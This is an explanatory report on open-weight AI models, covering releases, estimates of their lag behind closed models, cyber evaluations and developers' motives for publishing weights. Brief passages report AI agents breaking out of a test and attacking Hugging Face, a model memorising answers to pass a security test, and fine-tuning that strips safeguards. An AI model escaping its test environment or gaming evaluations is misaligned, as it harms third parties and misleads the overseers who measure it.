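# Open-weight AI models and the race between AI developers

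## What are open weights, and in what sense are AI developers racing?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The best-known AI systems, including OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, are closed. Customers use them over the internet, through a service run by the developer or a licensed host, and never hold a copy. Since 2024 a handful of American and Chinese companies have published models not far behind the closed ones, and the American technology industry is now arguing about how to respond. Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026) reports that supporters expect wider access and more competition, while critics raise safety concerns.

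A narrower question in that dispute is how a strong free model might affect the competition between AI developers and between the states they come from. It might speed everyone up. It might also make winning less valuable, or lead rivals to realize that they had been overrating one another.

### What a download contains and permits

A model's weights are numbers. A language model converts text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights start out random, which makes the predictions useless, and training gradually adjusts them over an enormous quantity of text until the predictions become good. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the weights as the result of a very resource-intensive process and as the part that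 defines how a model behaves. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights gets the result of that process without paying for the training.

People usually give a model's size as its number of parameters. The file size depends on that number and on how precisely each parameter is stored. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. The version Moonshot published stores them less precisely and takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). No home computer can hold that in its working memory. Muse Glimmer, from Meta, has 30 billion parameters, and Digital Trends' *Meta’s new AI model runs entirely offline* reports that a compressed version fits on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and loses about 1% in accuracy. Anyone can download either model, but only Muse Glimmer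 is practical to run on a home computer.

Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only part of the network. Amazon's Ergo, for example, has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses about 55 billion of them for any one token, according to Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model*. This design reduces computation much more than memory use, because the next token may need a different part of the network. A company that hosts such a model still has to pay for servers with enough memory to hold the whole model.

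A user who has the weights and a suitable machine can run the model offline, without an account or anyone logging the questions. The user can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples to change its behaviour, and can share the altered version. Özcan and colleagues stress that the developer cannot recall a published model, and that a user can remove its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, with little money or effort. Users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident while training a model for something else.

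A closed model offered as a service differs on nearly all of these points. The company running it can filter requests, watch for misuse, change the model overnight or cut a customer off. Those controls can also hinder legitimate work. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish their open models. Hugging Face tried to use closed frontier models in its defence, but their guardrails blocked its requests. It used GLM instead, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* recounts.

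Open weights also give the public less than open source does. In software, open source means that the public gets the human-readable code and the right to use, change and redistribute it. For AI models, Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term for releases that include the training data and training code along with the weights, as the research institute Ai2 does with its OLMo models. He treats openness as a spectrum, with NVIDIA's Nemotron models somewhere in the middle because much, but not all, of their data is published. Without the training data and code, outsiders can use and modify a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it. Almost every well-known "open" model is released this way. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that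 is asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

Some developers release weights under permissive software licences, which allow nearly everything, while others add conditions. Moonshot lets anyone use, modify and redistribute Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, but a company that sells access to the model and takes in more than 20 million dollars a year needs a separate agreement, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It is unclear how much such terms can restrain a determined user. Lambert notes that courts have not tested many of them, and RedMonk adds that it is not legally settled whether copyright covers weights at all. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence forbade it.

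### The main releases

The table lists the open releases that matter most for the argument about racing. Each date is when the weights became available, which can differ from the announcement date.

| Weights published | Model | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 405 billion |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 671 billion |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | about 120 billion |
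| 16 June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | 753 billion |
| 27 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 2.8 trillion |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Meta (US) | 30 billion |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | 753 billion |
| 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 2.8 trillion |
| 1 December 2026 | Ergo | Amazon (US) | 1.1 trillion |

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reports that the company met that deadline. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights twelve days later. RedMonk considers a delay of 10 to 14 days typical of Chinese developers, and says American developers in many cases take a hundred days or more to release weights,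 if they release them at all. Two of the newest American releases are exceptions. Meta put Muse Glimmer's weights online on launch day, according to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026), and Amazon did the same with Ergo.

Companies in the table do not necessarily publish the weights of all their models. OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed. Meta moved from its open Llama series to closed models and has since partly returned to open ones.

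### What kind of race

A more familiar rivalry helps explain the terms used to describe racing. Suppose two newspapers are after the same story about a corrupt mayor.

The *frontier* is the most that either paper has printed so far, excluding what reporters still have in their notebooks. In AI, it is the highest capability that any publicly available model has reached by a given date. A paper that is a day ahead of the other has a *lead* of a day. An AI developer's lead is its distance from its nearest rival, measured in months or in capability. Willison reported that when Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its index of general ability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, and the best models from OpenAI and Google had 53. By that measure, Opus 5.5 marked the frontier and Anthropic led by three points. Rankings vary by test. RedMonk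 found the earlier Kimi K3 third on one coding test and tenth on a test of longer, more practical tasks.

The *stakes* are the difference between what a newspaper gets if it prints first and what it gets if its rival does. They are small if the town will buy both papers, and very large if the loser will have to close. The stakes for an AI developer or a state likewise depend as much on how bad losing is as on how good winning is.

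A developer's *safety margin* is the time, testing and safeguards it applies beyond what it needs to ship a working product. *Race dynamics* are the pressure on each developer to release earlier, or to skip safety work, because a competitor may release first. This can happen even if no developer is reckless. Each might prefer that all of them keep their safety margins, but still cut its own for fear that the others will cut theirs.

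Unlike newspapers racing to print a story first, AI developers have no agreed finishing line. Özcan and colleagues describe the first half of 2025 as a loop in which OpenAI and DeepSeek announced comparable models, OpenAI and Anthropic then released much better closed ones, and DeepSeek updated R1 and drew close again. Some people expect the first developer to reach a certain level of capability to keep its advantage permanently. Others expect developers to keep overtaking one another indefinitely, competing for customers and revenue in each round. Governments have also joined in. RedMonk reports that within a week of Kimi K3's release, the White House floated a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models.

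"Race" also covers two different things, how fast the frontier of AI moves and how many precautions a developer takes with each model. Either can change with little effect on the other. Speed determines how long governments, researchers and everyone else have to prepare for a given capability, while precautions determine how dangerous a given model is once it arrives.

Speed and precautions are connected, since precautions often take time. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But a precaution can also make a model less capable. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to make the model less useful to attackers. According to Moonshot, as reported by Metro Libre, the published model solves 81% of the problems on a hard internal security test, compared with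 90.5% for a version without the restriction. This precaution weakened the model but need not have delayed it. An open release could therefore slow development and still reduce precautions. If it cut closed developers' income, for instance, the next frontier model might arrive later and with less testing.

### Four ways a release could affect the race

Published weights make it cheaper to catch up, because a developer can start from an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, as SemiAnalysis notes, and Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further. Once the weights are public, any other developer with enough hardware can start from the same place. Developers often publish more than weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 with a detailed technical report and three pieces of the software it uses in training. A rival can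 also train its own model on a published model's outputs, which is called distillation. The claim is that all this shrinks the leader's lead, which speeds up the race and leaves the leader less time for caution.

A good free model may also lower the profit from being ahead. Moonshot charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, by Willison's comparison, and other companies can host the same weights and compete on price. Some people think lower profits give every developer less reason to hurry and leave the closed developers less money for the next round of training. Others think the opposite, that a leader whose advantage fades in months has to keep releasing better models to stay in business. Dubach comes close to the second view in a personal blog post, *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, arguing that buyers can wait or switch because open models are only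 a few months behind, and that the danger for the leading companies is that nobody stays first for long.

Open-weight models also put pressure on release dates. Suppose a closed developer has finished a model and plans two more months of tests. The model earns nothing during the tests, and if a free model of similar quality appears in that time, the developer will lose some of its intended customers. The claim is that this pressure leads closed developers to release models earlier, shorten their tests, or relax the rules that would have made them wait.

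The last route is information, because published weights let rivals test a model directly. With a closed model, they have to rely on the developer's claims and whatever the service lets them see. The benchmark results that Moonshot presented with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October came from its own tests, and news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* pointed out that nobody had yet checked them independently. Since 4 November, any laboratory or government with the hardware has been able to run its own tests on the model for as long as it likes, without Moonshot's knowledge. The hopeful claim is that this calms a race, because a developer or state that overrates its rivals will cut corners to beat competition that doesn't exist. But a leader that learns its rival is closer than it had thought may decide to speed up.

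## How far behind the best closed models are open-weight models?

Estimates published in 2026 put the best open-weight models two to ten months behind the best closed ones. Much of that range comes from differences in how people measure the lag. Two people comparing the same models on the same day can honestly report lags that differ by a factor of two.

### Counting the days

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a very simple method to measure an open model's lag at release. He looks up the model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores old and new models on one scale. He then finds the first day on which the public could use a closed model that scored at least as high. The lag is the time from that day to the day the open weights came out.

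Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September 2026, and Moonshot published the Kimi weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, when Raschka did the calculation, so the standing lag, counted from Fable 5.1's result to that day, was 93 days. A standing lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops.

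The standing lag can drop sharply. If Moonshot had been the only company publishing weights, the lag would have been 95 days when Kimi K3 came out on 27 July, risen to 195 by 4 November, and then fallen to 64 overnight. Its average over those hundred days would have been about 145. An estimate that averages over every day of a period will therefore usually be higher than one based only on release days, even if both use the same scores.

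The gap also depends on the end date. Counting to 23 October, when Kimi K3.1 Pro first went on sale, gives 52 days instead of 64. The shorter figure better measures how quickly Moonshot caught up, but outsiders couldn't download a model that good until day 64.

Raschka's other lags at release are 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, with no obvious trend. Ergo was the best American open model when Amazon published it on 1 December, but Kimi K3.1 Pro was already out and scored higher. The best open model from any country was 91 days behind that day.

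All of these figures describe the past. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points to Kimi's 337, and nobody can know how long that gap will last until an open model closes it.

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has measured the lag several times using its own index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a version of that index restricted to hacking ability. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluates Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues,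 2026), from SemiAnalysis, measures how long open models took to pass certain landmark closed ones.

| Published | Estimate by | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2023 | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, combined abilities | about 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
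| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | Time to pass two landmark closed models | 4.8 and 6 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | about 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 64 days at release, 93 standing |

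For its May 2026 figure, Epoch took the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Scores on a combined index are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model beat it in at least 5% of the resamples.

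That rule is generous because a model that is probably worse can still pass. Kimi K2.6, published on 20 April, scored 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so by score alone Kimi was at least five months behind. But the plausible range for Kimi's score was about 148 to 159, which overlaps with the ranges for Gemini 3 Pro and several later closed models. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

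Measuring the gap in points requires no such rule. The gap averaged 8 points, which Epoch compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so the four-month figure may understate how much better the closed models were.

Epoch used a slightly different method for its earlier estimate. It plotted the best closed score and the best open score over time, then measured how many months separated the two lines at each level of ability. The average gap was 3.5 months, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 5.3. The gap also varied a good deal. Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model of the time on Epoch's index, whereas Raschka puts it 71 days behind. Because the range is so wide and the method changed, the increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models have fallen further behind.

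Mozilla's figure is based on estimates by METR, a research organisation, of the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's results and found that open models were about 4.4 months behind and that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. In this fit, the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, or a factor of about 1.74. The task length for open models doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would move ahead in less than a year, but the fit is weak evidence for that forecast because it comes from what Mozilla calls a simplified reproduction.

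Cloutier and colleagues argue that no single set of tests suits the whole period, because developers train towards each popular benchmark until it no longer separates good models from bad. They divide the period into eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to pass the closed model that began each era. For "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, this took 8.5 months, from OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 to an updated DeepSeek-R1 in May 2025. In the current era of agents, which carry out long jobs such as programming, open models took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5 (with Kimi K2.6) and 6 months to pass GPT-5.2 (with GLM-5.2).

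They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. Going from 8.5 months to 4.8 is close to halving, but going from 8.5 to 6 is not, and three eras give only two ratios to judge by. They also measure the time open models take to reach each era's first model, while closed models keep improving. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Open models could therefore reach each era's first model faster and faster without getting any closer to the current leader.

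The measured gap depends at least as much on the task as on the method. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, the building of web pages, in tests by the evaluation company Arena. Until then, American policymakers had been reassured by estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Mozilla reports, however, that Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on professional work graded by experts. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about 63 comparisons in 100. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

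Most of these figures also describe very large models, which need servers to run. The lag is longer for models that people can run at home. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

### Hacking ability and the government tests

Governments have examined cyber capabilities most closely, because a model that can find and exploit software flaws is useful to attackers as well as defenders. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those suited to an expert with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

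The institute also ran longer simulations. One was a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a weaker closed model that was also seven months older. AISI gives these results less weight because it has fewer simulations than short tasks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long task.

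Through most of 2025, AISI's internal tests had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the 2026 result suggests the gap has narrowed. But AISI warned against assuming that the narrowing would continue. Two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually big jumps in April 2026, and no open model had yet been tested against them.

Results for the next two open-weight releases were mixed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models. TechInformed reports that in a simulated attack on a network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models.

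Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that, like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, it could build complete working exploits on its own. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on a test that uses flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, while Mythos Preview succeeded in 56. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so an open model had nearly caught up on that test in about four months. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was arguing that the release was dangerous, but Barry's estimate that the same model was 6 to 7 months behind is not very different. A model can be closer behind on one kind of exploit than across hacking as a whole.

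CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, the largest gap among the official estimates. Epoch's estimate, published the same month, was four months. The two differ partly because CAISI judged one model, while Epoch averaged over whichever open model was best each day under a lenient rule. CAISI had also tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but still behind the leading American ones.

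### Public and private tests

Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, so a developer can train a model on them, by accident or on purpose, or build thousands of closely similar practice tasks. This raises the model's score more than its usefulness. A private benchmark avoids some of this by keeping its questions secret.

Open-weight models appear to be much further behind closed ones on private benchmarks than on public ones. A 2026 comparison used nine public and eight private benchmarks, and measured the months between the first closed model and the first open one to cross each score threshold. The thresholds were usually five percentage points apart. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. By this measure, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown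 since, which is the opposite of what SemiAnalysis found.

Epoch lists the effect as a reason its own estimate may be too low, and suggests it occurs because developers of open models tune them harder to public benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues report similar evidence from their own use. Kimi K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on their chosen tests, but they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better software around it.

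Private tests have their own problems, several of which would exaggerate the gap. Testers don't want to send secret questions to a Chinese developer's servers, so they often use another company that hosts the open model. Some hosts' versions have subtle, hard-to-detect faults that lower the model's scores. Some "private" tests are also not fully hidden from closed-model developers. OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, which could have helped its models. Finally, all the tests that the comparison classed as reasoning were private, so some of the gap may reflect open models' weakness at reasoning rather than the secrecy of the tests.

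Open models don't always do worse on fresh material. The security company A Security built new web applications with hidden flaws, which no model could have seen in training. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, matching or beating all five closed models in the test. But those five came from Google, xAI and OpenAI. Because the test included none of Anthropic's models, it can't show that open models had reached the frontier.

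Closed models memorise test material as well. The security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models. Memorisation distorts estimates of the lag only if one side memorises more or gains more from it.

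The true gap in general ability is probably wider than the four months that public benchmarks suggest, but it is hard to say by how much. The estimate of eight to ten months may be too high because of the hosting problem, but it is hard to dismiss because CAISI separately estimated eight.

### Models held back before release

Every figure so far measures the lag from when a closed model becomes available, but its developer may have had it for much longer. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. They also calculate that Anthropic took 114 days to release Fable 5 if it finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026.

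Adding those 114 days to the lag would overstate it, because developers of open models also take time between training and release. Only the difference between the two delays should be added, and outsiders can usually only guess at it. The correction still matters for a race, because a rival or government judging who is ahead needs to know what the leader has in its laboratory, whereas a customer cares about what is on sale. The delay also affects how much of a lead a developer can use for testing.

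### What could keep the lag steady

If the lag has stayed at a few months since 2023, as Epoch's averages suggest, open models have improved about as fast as closed ones. Open developers may well be relying on the leaders' work, either by copying published ideas or through distillation, but a steady lag doesn't prove it. The same lag would appear if both groups were improving independently at the same pace, with better chips and shared research, and the open developers had started later or had less computing power.

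Most of the strongest open models are Chinese and most of the strongest closed ones are American, so the lag between open and closed models is partly a lag between China and the United States. In Epoch's scores from spring 2026, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus had 149.1, and Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, released about three weeks later, had 151.6. The leading American models were above 156, well ahead of Alibaba's model even though its weights were private. Two companies are weak evidence, but the comparison suggests that some of the open-weight lag is unrelated to publishing weights.

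The lag also doesn't measure the overall speed of the race. If open releases helped every developer, so that both closed and open models reached each level of ability in half the time, a six-month lag would shrink to three months. If the closed developers then sped up further and restored their six-month lead, the lag would be the same as before, but the frontier would be moving at least twice as fast.

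## Why do developers release their weights?

Training a model near the frontier is expensive, and publishing its weights gives every rival a free copy. A developer competing with those rivals therefore needs a reason to publish. It may expect outsiders to help it more than the release helps its rivals. Or it may want something other than first place, such as customers, influence or sales of another product.

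### Release as a move in a game

In *Why Open Source?*, Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) consider only the first kind of reason. They use game theory to model the AI race. Each player is a company or a country that chooses whether to open its model or keep it closed. If it opens the model, outsiders contribute bug fixes and improvements, and a better reputation helps it recruit, but its rivals also learn from the release.

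In symbols, player *i* ends up with progress

μᵢ = dᵢ + δᵢaᵢ + Σ Δⱼᵢaⱼ

Here dᵢ is what the player achieves by its own work, and aᵢ is 1 if it opens and 0 if it doesn't. The community's contribution is δᵢ. The last term adds up what the player learns from every rival *j* that opens. A player's payoff is its own progress minus that of its best rival, so its payoff can fall even when it makes progress.

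A player should therefore release its weights if the community would add more to its progress than the release would add to the best rival's. What weaker rivals learn matters only if it makes one of them the best rival.

Suppose a leader can reach 100 points alone, a runner-up 92 and a trailing developer 70. Any of them would gain 4 points from the community by releasing its weights. If the leader released its weights, the runner-up would gain 8 points and the trailing developer 15. If the runner-up did, the leader would gain 5 and the trailing developer 12. The others have less to learn from the trailing developer, so its release would add 1 point for the leader and 2 for the runner-up.

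| Who opens | Leader | Runner-up | Trailing developer | Opener's distance from its best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 92 | 70 | |
| Only the leader | 104 | 100 | 85 | +4 (was +8) |
| Only the runner-up | 105 | 96 | 82 | −9 (was −8) |
| Only the trailing developer | 101 | 94 | 74 | −27 (was −30) |

Only the trailing developer gains by releasing its weights. Once it has done so, the other two would still lose by releasing theirs, so the result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no developer can do better by changing its own choice alone.

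If all three developers released their weights, the leader would reach 110 points instead of 101, and the others would gain even more. But the leader would then be only 4 points ahead instead of 7, so it keeps its weights closed. In this example, the frontier advances more slowly because the leader wants to stay ahead.

The trailing developer's release can also shrink the leader's lead much more than it does in the table. If the runner-up gained 9 points from the release instead of 2, it would draw level with the leader at 101. The trailing developer would have no reason to mind, because its best rival would still be 27 points ahead.

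Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that developers further back in the race have more reason to release their weights. This depends on the assumption that leaders learn little from a weak developer's release, which they call reasonable but don't derive. A trailing developer might, for example, have found a much cheaper way to train models. If releasing its weights helped the leader gain 5 points instead of 1, the trailing developer would do better to stay closed, because releasing would leave it 31 points behind instead of 30.

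The payoff also fits poorly with their description of the race as winner-takes-all. A developer that narrows its gap from 30 points to 27 has still lost. If only first place were worth anything, the trailing developer in the example would have no reason to prefer either releasing its weights or withholding them.

In a second version of the game, players can open partially, for example by publishing weights but withholding the data. The runner-up learns more from a trailing developer's release than the leader does, so the trailing developer might share only as much as it can without letting the runner-up overtake the leader, which would leave it with a stronger top rival. That is one possible reason to publish weights and little else, though companies also have simpler reasons, such as not wanting to reveal what they trained on.

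### What the game leaves out

As a first step, Mladenovic and colleagues leave out most economic and political detail. Nobody in their game sells anything, so a developer never loses customers by opening a model. The game also leaves out misuse of released models and developers' choices about how careful to be. All players choose once, simultaneously, knowing exactly what everyone would gain. A real developer, by contrast, can sell access to a model for six months and publish the weights when it has something better to sell.

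*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) treats money as part of the decision. In its game, one company has built a general-purpose model, another adapts it to a particular job, and the two bargain over the revenue. The first company chooses how open to make its model. Openness makes the model cheaper to adapt and shifts the cost of running it to users. But the first company gives up fees, gets only a better reputation in return, and has to pay for preparing the release, including managing the safety risks.

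The first company usually prefers to keep a strong model closed, because customers will pay for it as it is. Few customers would pay full price for a weak model, so the company may do better by opening it partially so that someone else improves it. Qiu and colleagues find a similar pattern in real releases, where better models tend to have more closed components. But their game has no competing developer of general-purpose models, so it can't show how a release affects a race.

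In the first game, whether a developer releases its weights depends on its position in the race, while in the second it depends on how good the particular model is. A leading company in the second game might well publish a weaker model while selling its best one.

### Meta's changes of policy

Meta is a useful test case because it has switched between open and closed models. It began publishing its Llama models in February 2023. When it released Llama 2 that July, it said its teams could learn from how other people used the models, Fortune (2023) reported. This is the community contribution that Mladenovic and colleagues refer to.

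A year later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an open letter in favour of open-source AI. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) reported that doubters thought Meta was doing this because it had come late to AI and wanted to disrupt the field with a powerful free model. That fits the prediction about trailing developers, but the motive differs. The doubters suspected Meta of wanting to hurt the leaders' business, whereas a player in the game opens its model to improve it.

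Meta then fell further behind and began to keep new models closed, the opposite of what the game predicts. Llama 4 disappointed in April 2025. By July, Zuckerberg was signalling that Meta would not open all of its future models (Bellan, 2025, *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*). Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was closed. La Nación's *Mark Zuckerberg pide a EE.UU. abrir el juego de la IA* (2026) says Meta made this change after falling behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

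Nobody has measured how much help Meta expects from outsiders or how much its rivals could learn from it, and with suitable guesses about these the game can fit any decision. Its prediction would match Meta's decision if, for example, Meta had come to expect less help or its rivals now had more to learn.

Changes in Meta's business offer a better explanation. Columbia Journalism Review noted in the Llama years that Meta, unlike Google, Microsoft and Amazon, had no cloud service to host its models for customers. Open weights let those companies host Llama instead. In July 2026, however, Meta began selling access to Muse Spark, its first paid model according to La Nación. Meta has more to lose by releasing the weights of a model it charges for.

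In August 2026 Meta published the small Muse Glimmer model together with a long essay by Zuckerberg. His main argument was that most other laboratories build AI for companies and governments, so institutions will gain power at the expense of individuals if those laboratories lead (Kelvin Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (Nolan, 2026) suggests more ordinary motives: Meta's recent models had fallen short of the leaders', and it wanted to regain momentum, reassure investors and have a political argument for government support. PPC Land could not find the word "advertising" in the 6,542-word essay, although Meta makes most of its money from advertising.

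Two months later, Meta had a model it considered equal to the best. It launched this model, Muse Wonder, on 12 October as a closed product costing up to 200 dollars a month, and offered the most advanced versions directly to businesses, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta AI*. Three days later, it published the weights of an older model with 816 billion parameters, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

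If Meta had cared only about spreading power, it would have published Muse Wonder. The essay's argument may still be sincere, but it doesn't explain which of the two models Meta gave away, whereas revenue and the risk of helping rivals do.

A developer could also keep its best model closed for safety reasons. Meta says that it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds Meta's rules require for release. Zuckerberg has also promised Meta's independent directors the power to approve those criteria, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily tell how much such rules matter, because a company trying to protect its revenue would often keep its best model closed too.

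### Giving away the second-best model

OpenAI and Google publish weaker models and keep their best ones closed, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* notes. OpenAI released gpt-oss seven months after DeepSeek-R1 drew attention to China's open models.

A leading developer with several models can release the weights of one from which its closest rival would learn very little, and still gain reputation and outside improvements. This could explain why two of the leaders have released open models, although the theory predicts that trailing developers will do so. Mladenovic and colleagues assume that each developer has only one model, so their condition for opening works better when applied to each model separately. It then implies that the weaker models are the ones to open, as Qiu and colleagues also conclude.

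A developer may also be competing in a smaller race, for the best open model or the best American one. Lambert (2026) writes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that the American company Reflection and the French company Mistral announced new models in the same week as Muse Spark Open, but Meta's model was stronger and its weights were published first. He estimates that without Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam, more than twenty Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. A company that can't beat Anthropic may still win customers who want an American model they can download.

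### Who has the chips?

Moonshot is an exception because it publishes its best models. Kimi K3 was strong enough to attract more paying customers than the company could serve. According to Scientific American, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model because it had run out of computing capacity.

American export controls have limited Chinese developers' access to advanced chips since 2022. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets a developer use computing capacity that other companies have already paid for. Moonshot can't earn subscription fees from people it has no machines to serve. If an American host serves them instead, Moonshot at least gains users and influence, and it can keep selling its own service to as many customers as it can serve. Chan thinks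 the chip shortage makes opening their models more attractive to Chinese developers, but doesn't fully explain why they do it.

Moonshot also trails the American leaders, so its behaviour fits the prediction about trailing developers equally well. Alibaba helps a little to separate the two explanations, because it is behind too but has a large cloud business and can host its own models. Alderson reports in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that Alibaba has increasingly offered new models first, and sometimes only, through its own service. This suggests that the capacity to host models matters as well as being behind. The evidence is thin, though, and Alibaba has not stopped publishing weights. In August 2026 The Straits Times still counted its Qwen3.8-Max among the leading Chinese open-weight models.

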